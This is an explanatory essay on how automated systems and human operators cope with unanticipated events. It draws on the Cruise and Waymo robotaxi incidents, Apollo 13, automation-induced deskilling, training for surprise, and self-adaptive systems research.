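| Switching condition | Water leaves only through the valve, at no more than 2.5 cubic metres a minute | The inlet pipe tears a hole in the tank wall |

If the gauge froze, the backup would never take over, so designers could also trigger it when the water balance has a large residual. Each extra trigger covers more events, but it can cause false alarms and depends on its own assumptions.

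### The Cruise pull-over

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had five "degraded states" for malfunctions, according to an investigation report it released (Cruise, 2024). With a minor fault, the car finished its shift. With more serious faults, it completed its trip and went for repair, pulled over, or slowed to a stop away from intersections. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, separate rules determined whether the car stayed put or pulled over, depending on what it had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

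On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. An analysis in the report by the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructs what followed.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian, but the car registers a side impact |
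| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car calculated the point of impact from where its laser sensors had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, those sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the car classified the collision as a side impact.

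The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its rules for a side impact required it to stop in the outermost lane. Although it was already in that lane, it set off again because its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place.

Better pedestrian recognition would not have changed this choice because, as Exponent points out, the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. The fallback required the woman's location at a moment when the sensors could barely detect her.

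The degraded state that finally stopped the robotaxi was meant for malfunctions. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without it, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet. This supports having several fallbacks with different triggers, because the wheel sensors detected that something was wrong even though they had no information about a person.

The industry calls the intended result of a pull-over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that the standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. He argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, and that a brief wait for remote staff is justified.

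In this case, a short wait would probably have helped. Remote workers connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged designs that clear the lane quickly. He also warns that Cruise commissioned the investigation and had an interest in a favourable account.

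In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that with the update the car would have stayed still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so at that rate they would have had between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions on average. More road testing would therefore have been a poor way to find the problem. Designers could have found it much more easily by asking what the car would do if it misjudged the place of impact.

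### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025. They waited for help, and many of them waited at the same time.

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that they could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

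Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it may be counting the same stoppages, since one car can stop several times. In at least 63 instances, people had to retrieve cars by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

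Waymo's hotline for emergency crews also depended on overloaded staff. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. This seems right. A short pause to check is sensible for a single car at a dark junction. But in the terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for abstaining rose with every other car already waiting, and a decision based only on a car's own junction does not account for this.

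A car waiting in a traffic lane is also unsafe, at least when it blocks an ambulance. Some of the cars blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which is hard if remote workers treat each car separately. Waymo eventually suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

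### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs two minutes of help every 100 minutes. The average number of helpers at work is

1,000 × 2/100 = 20.

The company needs a few more than 20 helpers, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary as standard queueing formulas assume, about one in five has to wait when there are 25 helpers. With 30 helpers, it's about one in 40.

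If a power cut makes each car request help every five minutes, the number of helpers needed becomes 1,000 × 2/5 = 400. The ten spare helpers make little difference, because they were there to cover requests that coincide by chance, and these requests have a common cause.

With only 20 helpers, the fleet almost stops. They can answer ten requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 100 minutes on average. In that time, a car spends two minutes getting the answer, three driving to the next dark junction, and 95 waiting.

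In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. At two minutes per request, as in the example, they could answer each car about once every 86 minutes. Sharing workers between cities helps, because a power cut in one city doesn't raise demand in the others. But if 1,000 of the 3,000 cars sent a request every five minutes and the rest sent them at the normal rate, the company would need 440 workers.

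Hiring enough remote staff for the worst day would leave most of them idle on all other days. Answering the question once for the whole fleet is cheaper. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's hearing in March 2026 that the company can now do this by telling its cars about a regional outage, so that they don't need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. Waymo also described a system for ranking urgent problems and more training for hotline staff. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would expand its capacity.

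The update should help in another power cut, though it also lets through any mistakes the old checks would have caught. The update works only if the message reaches the cars, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also disrupted mobile phone networks. An earthquake could damage roads, traffic lights and networks together. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

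Other common causes have already appeared in two events, and a message about dark traffic lights would not have helped in either. During the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several cars stalled when heavy rain flooded the city's streets (Slashdot, 2026, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*).

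There is no common standard for remote assistance. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned companies about it and found a "patchwork of safety practices". Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

### Principles for unexpected events

Marron and colleagues proposed in 2020 that designers give autonomous systems general rules for unforeseen events, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Designers would separately define what counts as not understanding and how each machine slows down. A car on a highway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle on a factory floor might stop.

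Their other principles fall into three groups:

- **Behaviour:** The system probes unfamiliar objects, for instance by nudging a box to find out whether it is empty. It notices when an action has not had the expected result, looks further ahead, and keeps alternative ways to finish its task.
- **Knowledge:** The system knows what its own sensors and motors can do and has basic knowledge of the world, such as how fast people walk. It also collects news and warnings while it runs, and learns from experience.
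- **Other people and machines:** The system asks for help, lets outsiders help it, announces its intentions, shares what it knows, negotiates, and copies others where that makes sense. Designers settle in advance who is responsible for what.

Marron and colleagues also want systems to have responsibilities beyond their immediate goal. A taxi that cannot finish a trip should find its passenger another way to travel. They illustrate the principles with examples but do not test them, and they call the list preliminary.

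The two robotaxi cases provide a rough test of the principles, two of which would have applied directly to the Cruise collision. The car had tracked the pedestrian for about 38 seconds before hitting her, and basic knowledge of the world includes the fact that people do not vanish. The slipping wheel was also a sign that the pull-over was not going as expected. But the rule about slowing down would not have helped by itself, because the car had a definite, wrong interpretation of the collision. Like Chow's rule, it works only if the system first recognises that it does not understand.

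Robotaxi companies now use several of these ideas, although they may have developed them independently. Waymo's outage messages are an example of collecting news while the system runs. The company has also trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

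Marron and colleagues ask who should help a system, what skills the helper needs and what information the system should send, but their list omits a question raised by the power cut, which is how many systems might need help at once. Copying others can also fail when many systems are in trouble together. A robotaxi that followed human drivers through a junction where the traffic lights were out might do well, but one that copied the stalled robotaxi in front would lengthen the queue.

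### The costs of stopping

A cautious fallback will sometimes stop a system that was working well. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, and each makes a needless stop once every 1,000 hours of driving. The fleet would then make ten needless stops a day. GSMinfo cites an estimate from Cummings that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, so these stops would obstruct traffic for a total of about 200 minutes a day.

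Under Chow's rule, how cautious a system should be depends on both the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of waiting for help. After a collision with a person, it makes sense for a car to wait, because a wrong move can kill and such collisions are rare enough that remote staff can usually respond at once. At a dark traffic light in a citywide power cut, a car that has already checked for traffic gains less from asking remote staff, and the wait can be very long. A system instructed to stop and ask whenever in doubt would respond the same way in both situations.

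Some processes cannot be paused safely. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a hospital cannot switch off a ventilator when its software receives data it was not built to handle. A nuclear reactor continues to produce heat after it shuts down, at first about 6% of its full power, so operators have to keep cooling it. A weather service still has to issue a forecast as a cyclone approaches, even if it distrusts its learned model.

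Even where stopping is possible, it may be safe only for a while. The robotaxis that ran out of charge in July could not wait in traffic indefinitely. At the tank, closing the outlet valve at 1 metre saves 10 cubic metres of water but cuts off everyone who uses the water. If the water cools a furnace, the valve has to stay open, and those 10 cubic metres will last five minutes. Designers should work out how long each fallback remains safe, because operators have only that long to find a better response.

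## Operators who must improvise

When no procedure fits, operators have to find a response before the fallback stops being safe. Suppose the outlet valve has to stay open because the tank's water is cooling a furnace, and then the pump trips and the level gauge freezes.

### Working without a procedure

The operator first has to notice that something is wrong. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, defines the unexpected as a mismatch between perception and expectation that people cannot immediately manage through understanding or action. Here, the level reading stays at 3 metres even though there is the usual outflow and no inflow.

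At least three explanations fit the readings:

- The pump has tripped and the level gauge has frozen.
- The inflow meter has failed and water is still arriving.
- The pump has tripped and the outflow meter is wrong, so almost no water is leaving.

The operator asks the furnace crew to turn down the heat and then halves the outflow by hand. If water were still arriving at the usual rate, the level would now rise by 10 centimetres in a minute, so a gauge that stays at 3 metres is evidence against the idea that the inflow meter has failed. Halving the outflow also makes a full tank last 30 minutes instead of 15. Meanwhile, a colleague can open the roof hatch and measure the level with a rod. If the level is falling, the gauge has frozen.

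The operator chose an action that was reasonably safe under all three explanations and whose result helped rule one out. Paries and Somvang distinguish control aimed at symptoms from control aimed at causes. Saving water treats a symptom, but it makes sense to do that first if finding the cause may take longer than the tank takes to empty.

### Apollo 13

On 13 April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded in the Apollo 13 spacecraft, about 200,000 miles from Earth. The fuel cells used oxygen to make electricity and water, so the crew was about to lose its main supply of all three.

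So many readings went wrong at once on Apollo 13 that controllers in Houston first suspected the instruments. About 13 minutes after the explosion, the commander, Jim Lovell, looked out of a window and saw gas escaping into space. Controllers had the crew shut the valves feeding two of the three fuel cells to find out whether the leak was there. The leak continued, and because nobody could reopen the valves, the test ended any chance of landing on the Moon.

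Controllers also had the crew seal off a small oxygen tank needed for re-entry, move into the lunar module and shut down the command module to save its batteries. Engineers had designed the lunar module to support two people for about two days, but it now had to support three people for almost four days. When carbon dioxide built up, engineers on the ground worked out how to fit the command module's square filters to the lunar module's round sockets using plastic bags, cardboard and tape.

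The Apollo 13 crew got home before anybody knew why the oxygen tank had exploded. A review board later traced the explosion to damaged wiring inside the tank. *Extreme Problem Solving*, a NASA paper on future missions by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, quotes the flight director Gene Kranz as telling his team to "figure out what's working, and work with that for a safe return".

Controllers had outlined some of the response before the flight, when a simulated failure led them to draft ways to use the lunar module as a lifeboat. The crew also had a second spacecraft attached to the first, a kind of backup that few operators can count on.

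Improvisation can fail even when one person has the right idea. Paries and Somvang analyse the Mann Gulch fire of 1949 in Montana, where the foreman, Wagner Dodge, burned a patch of grass ahead of the flames and lay down in the ashes. He survived, but his crew did not follow him, and 13 firefighters died. They had no time to understand a technique none of them had seen.

### Bainbridge's argument

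In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice people need when it fails. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when the automation cannot cope.
2. Skills fade when people do not use them, and operators learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it.
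3. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary running requires.
4. People cannot watch attentively for hours when almost nothing happens, so they may also notice the problem late.

The most reliable automation may require the most operator training, even though it needs a person least often. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

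The fourth step has experimental support. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people without pilot training used a flight simulator. They detected over 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engines themselves. When automation monitored the engines and they had two other tasks, they detected far fewer of the faults it missed. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. Evidently they could still see the faults but had turned their attention to other work.

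Surveys of incidents provide similar evidence. Gouraud and colleagues report that a study of voluntary aviation reports in NASA's database found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents where investigators suspected over-reliance on automation. But investigators may well suspect over-reliance because somebody missed something, so the figure is weaker evidence of a link between the two than it seems.

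### More automation, harder failures

Automation can take over different amounts of an operator's job. At the tank, it could highlight the important readings, name the fault, recommend closing the valve, or close the valve itself. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

The researchers ranked the degrees of automation in each experiment from lowest to highest, and ranked people's performance at each degree. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. While the automation worked, tau averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to take over, tau averaged −0.34 across nine. People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to fall with more automation (average tau −0.29).

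The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from interpreting the situation to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over. The researchers therefore advise keeping operators involved in choosing actions when it matters that they take over well. The advice is plausible, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, both by the same research group.

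The rankings also leave out the size of the effects, so a small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one. Most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection criteria for the experiments reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in any fairly complex system, because the behaviour of such systems emerges from many interactions. They would rather derive design principles from observations in complex settings.

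The people in these experiments went back to a manual task they had already learned. An operator facing an unanticipated combination of faults has to take over and also work out what the task is. The loss might be larger in that case, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

Sebok and Wickens (2017), in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, tried to predict how people respond to unexpected failures, which they call black swans. The lumberjacks in the title refer to the trade-off that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder. Their three software tools cover an aircraft's flight management system, a remotely controlled robotic arm and a process that controls the air in spacecraft cabins or similar environments. All three model whether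 a person will notice a visible sign of failure, which is less likely if the sign is faint, unexpected or far from where the person is looking.

The first tool ranked three cockpit designs in the same order as experts did, which shows agreement with expert opinion rather than with measured performance. The researchers compared the other two tools' predictions with people's behaviour, including the time they took to detect and repair faults under four automation conditions. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) had earlier checked a model of visual attention against data on pilots who failed to notice unexpected events.

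These tools could help a designer choose where to put a warning light. However, the experimenters planned the failures in such tests, so only the participants are surprised. The models also handle noticing a failure better than inventing a response to it.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

Medicine provides a test of Bainbridge's second step, that unused skills fade. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use a machine learning system that marks possible growths on the screen.

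Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

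| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, with the system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with the system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6.0 percentage points without AI has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

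But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the drop. At the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas in ways that age and sex do not capture, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they were initially highest, as would be expected if those initial rates had been high partly by luck.

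The last row of the table shows that even with the system on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI arrived, although Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which this system raised detection by about 20%. The difference could be due to chance, but a change in patients or workload would explain it at least as well as a loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the result an early signal.

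A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it. It was 36.3% afterwards, which was no real improvement on the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

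Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The trial does not rule out a lasting loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the size of the Polish drop.

Both studies concern familiar work, so they are weak evidence for or against a decline in the ability to improvise. Adenomas are common, and the doctors knew when the system was off. A doctor who has become slightly worse at spotting adenomas might be no worse at reasoning through a complication nobody has seen before.

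### Who lacks the knowledge

Human factors researchers sometimes classify events by both what is known about the world and what the person responding knows. Applying this classification to the tank shows why operators need more than one kind of preparation.

| | The operator knows what to do | The operator does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Others know** | An ordinary pump trip: follow the instruction | A fault that a sister plant had last year: get help quickly |
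| **Nobody else knows** | The gauge sticks on cold mornings, but no one wrote it down: record it | The pump trips and the gauge freezes: improvise |

Reserve expertise helps with the top right cell, and reviews help with the bottom left. Training for surprise targets the bottom right cell, where its value is hardest to test.

### Training for surprise

Paries and Somvang report evidence that the more people train to follow set patterns in anticipated situations, the more an unexpected one may destabilise them. Plants still need drills, because operators learn from them how to deal with a pipe rupture.

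One solution is to vary the drills. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise failures in a simulator of an aircraft they did not know well. Ten practised in a varied and unpredictable way, and the other ten practised the same failures predictably. The first group took longer to identify failures during practice, but they understood the problem better and performed better in a later surprise scenario.

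This is encouraging, since it takes little effort to reorder the scenarios that pilots practise anyway. The experiment shows that people can learn to apply what they know when they aren't expecting to need it. But the groups were small, and because the surprise scenario called for knowledge from the training, the experiment doesn't show whether people can handle a failure outside what they know.

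Paries and Somvang also describe techniques for reasoning under uncertainty. In the "crystal ball" exercise, an instructor tells a team that an infallible crystal ball has shown its explanation to be wrong, and the team must find another that fits the same evidence. At Three Mile Island, a challenge like this might have led the crew to doubt the pressurizer level. Whether such exercises improve performance in real emergencies is unclear.

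### Manual practice and injected failures

If skills fade without use, one possible remedy is to switch the automation off now and then. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested which skills had faded by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and taking away some of the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

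The study of pilots suggests that practice in moving the controls trains the skill that fades least. Operators at the tank would gain little from opening and closing the valve by hand every month, and more from covering the gauge for an hour and estimating the level from the two flow meters. The study measured what pilots had retained, so the benefit of such practice is still an inference.

Instructors can also make the automation fail on purpose. Sebok and Wickens recommend this because experiencing a failure may convince people more than hearing that one is possible. They cite an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. They still did not check everything they should have, and some people in the experiment followed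 wrong advice.

Companies that run computer networks go further and cause failures in the live system. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random, so that engineers find weaknesses during working hours. This is a good way to discover missing fallbacks, but it is possible only because losing one server does little harm, so a power plant could not practise this way on its reactor. Nobody seems to have measured, in a controlled study, how much the practice improves engineers' handling of new kinds of failure.

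### Reserve expertise and reviews

An operator who cannot explain an event may know someone who can. McTigue and colleagues count more than 80 specialists ready to respond when something goes wrong on the International Space Station. The specialists work in 22 disciplines, have over 600 years of combined console experience, and can see data that the astronauts on board often cannot.

Spaceflight has needed operators who can improvise. The 11 crewed Apollo missions had 362 anomalies, about 33 each. The space station had 67 high-priority anomalies from 2002 to 2019, and 18 of these involved its own systems and required urgent diagnosis. That is about one urgent diagnosis a year for a team of more than 80, though the team also does routine work.

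McTigue and colleagues credit this support for NASA's continued success. It probably helps, but they have no comparison with missions that lacked it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The first real comparison may come on the way to Mars, where a message can take 20 minutes each way. A crew of about four would then wait at least 40 minutes for an answer, much longer than the water at the tank would have lasted.

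Few organisations can afford a team like NASA's, and a team shared by many systems can be overwhelmed when many need help at once, as Waymo's remote staff were. A cheaper option is to keep a list of people who know the pump, the gauge and the control program, and to require that one of them answer within five minutes.

Reviews after incidents can turn one operator's improvisation into a procedure for everyone. In 2013, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. Much of that gain is in tasks that people repeat. After a review of the double fault at the tank, operators would know to close the valve ten minutes after the trip, but they might be no better prepared for the next unanticipated fault.

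### When the AI is wrong

Operators increasingly improvise with a machine learning system's answer in front of them. Designers often hope that an explanation or a confidence score will help them recognise when the answer is wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested AI explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) by asking 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by tying pneumonia to old age, lowered it by 11.3 points.

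Some clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The biased model's images highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have revealed the error. But showing them recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and that gain could be due to chance.

Explanations may work better where people can check them quickly. In a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) lists benefits of transparency in an experiment with an imperfect aid for air traffic controllers. A controller can compare a recommended route with the aircraft on the screen, but few clinicians know how to judge a highlighted X-ray.

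In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, seeing a model's confidence score helped people judge when to trust the model but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. The score can also stay high on an unfamiliar event, and an operator who sees "pump trip, 99%" may then stop looking for other explanations.

At the tank, showing the water balance next to the label would help more, because the operator could then see that the label leaves something unexplained. Neither experiment tested events that were new to both the model and the person, so choosing the best display for such an event is still largely a matter of judgement.

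### Building the capacity to adapt

Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that studies how organisations keep working under conditions they did not plan for. Its central claim is that organisations can build the capacity to adapt before they know what they will have to adapt to. In practice, this means having spare people and equipment, staff who can do each other's jobs, and operators with the authority to depart from a procedure. McTigue and colleagues use the school's four "cornerstones" (anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning) as one of their models.

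NASA had not prepared for the loss of both oxygen tanks on Apollo 13, but it had a second spacecraft, experts on call and controllers used to simulated failures. All of these would have been useful in many other emergencies.

The main objection is that such a capacity is hard to measure. Paries, who co-edited a guidebook on resilience engineering, and Somvang both acknowledge this. Regulators would have to formalise and monitor qualities such as flexibility and diversity, which the two call abstract and intangible. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a plant has a written procedure for a pipe rupture than whether its staff would cope without one.

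Waiting for real events to show whether training works would take too long. Suppose the company with 300 plants and a total of about three unanticipated events a year gives half of its plants extra training. If the training cut the share of these events that end badly from 40% to 20%, the company would need about 80 events in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Each group would have about 1.5 events a year, so the comparison would take more than 50 years, and both the plants and the training would change in that time.

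Supporters of resilience engineering respond by pointing to questionnaires that rate an organisation on the four abilities. These can reveal obvious gaps, but a high rating means little until somebody shows that highly rated organisations handle surprises better.

Exercises are a better way to test how well operators improvise. An outside team could choose a fault that the operators have never practised, introduce it into a simulator without warning and record how long they take to secure the furnace's cooling. With 80 crews trained in each way, the company could compare the training methods within a year. Landman and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 pilots. A regulator could also directly measure some of the things that improvisation depends on, such as how long a plant can run with its automation off, or how many specialists answer the phone within five minutes at 3 a.m.

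## Systems that adapt during the event

A system that adapts during an event uses information from the event to change its response before the event is over. The operator who halved the outflow to keep the furnace cool did something similar, working out that response from what the plant was doing at the time. By contrast, a novelty detector only raises an alarm, a fallback is prepared beforehand and stays the same whatever happens, and retraining comes after the event.

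Researchers call software of this kind self-adaptive. Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe the usual design as a loop that monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a change and carries it out. If such a program ran the tank during the pump trip with the frozen gauge, the loop might go like this:

1. It notices that the readings break the water balance.
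2. It revises its model of the situation. It stops trusting the gauge and estimates the level from the flow meters, subtracting 20 centimetres for each minute since the trip.
3. It chooses to halve the outflow, as the operator did.
4. It checks that the outflow meter now shows 1 cubic metre a minute. If not, it goes back to step 2.

Step 3 goes beyond a fallback because nobody wrote an instruction to halve the outflow. Step 4 is weaker than it looks because the outflow meter confirms that less water is leaving, but nothing confirms the estimated level.

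### A survey of the people who build them

Specialists disagree about whether such a loop can cope with an unanticipated change. Hezavehi, Weyns and their co-authors surveyed 51 researchers, mostly at meetings in 2019 and January 2020. Fifteen (29%) agreed that self-adaptive systems can deal only with anticipated changes, and 36 (71%) disagreed.

Nine of the sceptics argued that a system cannot monitor a change that nobody anticipated, and the other six argued that it cannot respond to a change it was not built for. The argument about monitoring holds for changes that no sensor measures, but not for every unanticipated change. A program that checks the tank's water balance will detect the frozen gauge even if nobody anticipated that fault.

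Of the 36 who disagreed, 23 pointed to methods that might work, including learning during operation and genetic algorithms, which vary existing plans and keep the best variants. Six said the answer depends on the kind, size or frequency of the change. Seven said adaptive systems should be able to do it in principle, but one of them conceded that this describes the field's aim and isn't evidence that it has succeeded.

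Some of the disagreement seems to be about words, since a sceptic and an optimist could expect the same behaviour from a system and still answer the question differently. Asked how a system could react to an unanticipated change, nine respondents suggested modifying existing actions and four suggested creating new ones, but three suggested a default fail-safe action, which is prepared in advance. Respondents also differed on whether a system is aware of a change once it observes odd symptoms or only once it has identified the cause.

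The survey also predates today's language-model agents, so it mostly records what specialists hoped for. They agreed more about safety. Forty-four of the 51 said that providing assurances was an open challenge for safety-critical systems, and seven urged caution, for instance because decisions in new situations can be risky.

### Who sets the new goal

*Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, a position paper (Dusparic and Cardozo, 2021), lists what a system would need to handle situations that neither it nor its designers foresaw. It would have to represent things it has no categories for, for example by working out that the weather matters at all before choosing between temperature and humidity. It would have to build new behaviour from existing behaviour, because learning from scratch while running could do damage. It would also have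 to recognise when it cannot achieve its goal and find a substitute.

The tank with a tripped pump is an example of that last case. It cannot keep supplying 2 cubic metres a minute for long, so halving the outflow changes the goal as well as the method. The furnace may or may not tolerate half its cooling water, and the tank's controller cannot determine how serious the loss of the furnace would be.

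Dusparic asks whether designers should let systems set their own behaviour and goals without a human supervisor, even once this becomes possible. She wants work on building ethical principles into such systems to come first. She also suggests a compromise in which the system tells a person that it can't reach the goal and lists the states it can reach. This seems right for the tank, where an operator has a few minutes to choose between 15 minutes of full cooling and 30 minutes of half. It would not have worked in Tempe, where the car had 5.6 seconds. For events that fast, designers have to decide beforehand which goals the system may give up, such as arriving on time.

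### Surprises in simulated worlds

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a programme called SAIL-ON that directly tested adaptation. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that some teams built generators of novelty and others built agents to cope with it. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in the agent's model of the world.

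The evaluators kept the generator secret during testing so that nobody could prepare an agent for particular novelties. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) adds that they did occasionally release small sets of already used novelties to help teams improve before the next round.

A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a simulated fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store guarded by missile launchers.

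| Level | What is new | Example for the jet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects | A town near the target where the jet must not fire |
| 2 | Agents | Missiles with a longer range |
| 3 | Actions | Launchers that can move |
| 4 | Relations | A launcher on more difficult terrain |
| 5 | Interactions | A damaged sensor that sends false data |
| 6 | Rules | A delay between every order to fire and the shot |
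| 7 | Goals | Launchers that hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| 8 | Events | An enemy jet that appears halfway through |

A higher level is not necessarily harder to handle. Each novelty usually has an easy, a medium and a hard version, and even these can overlap. In an example from Chadwick and colleagues, the missile's range follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 50 kilometres and a standard deviation of 2 in the easy version, and a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 2.5 in the medium one. A missile from the easy version would then fly farther than one from the medium version about 6% of the time.

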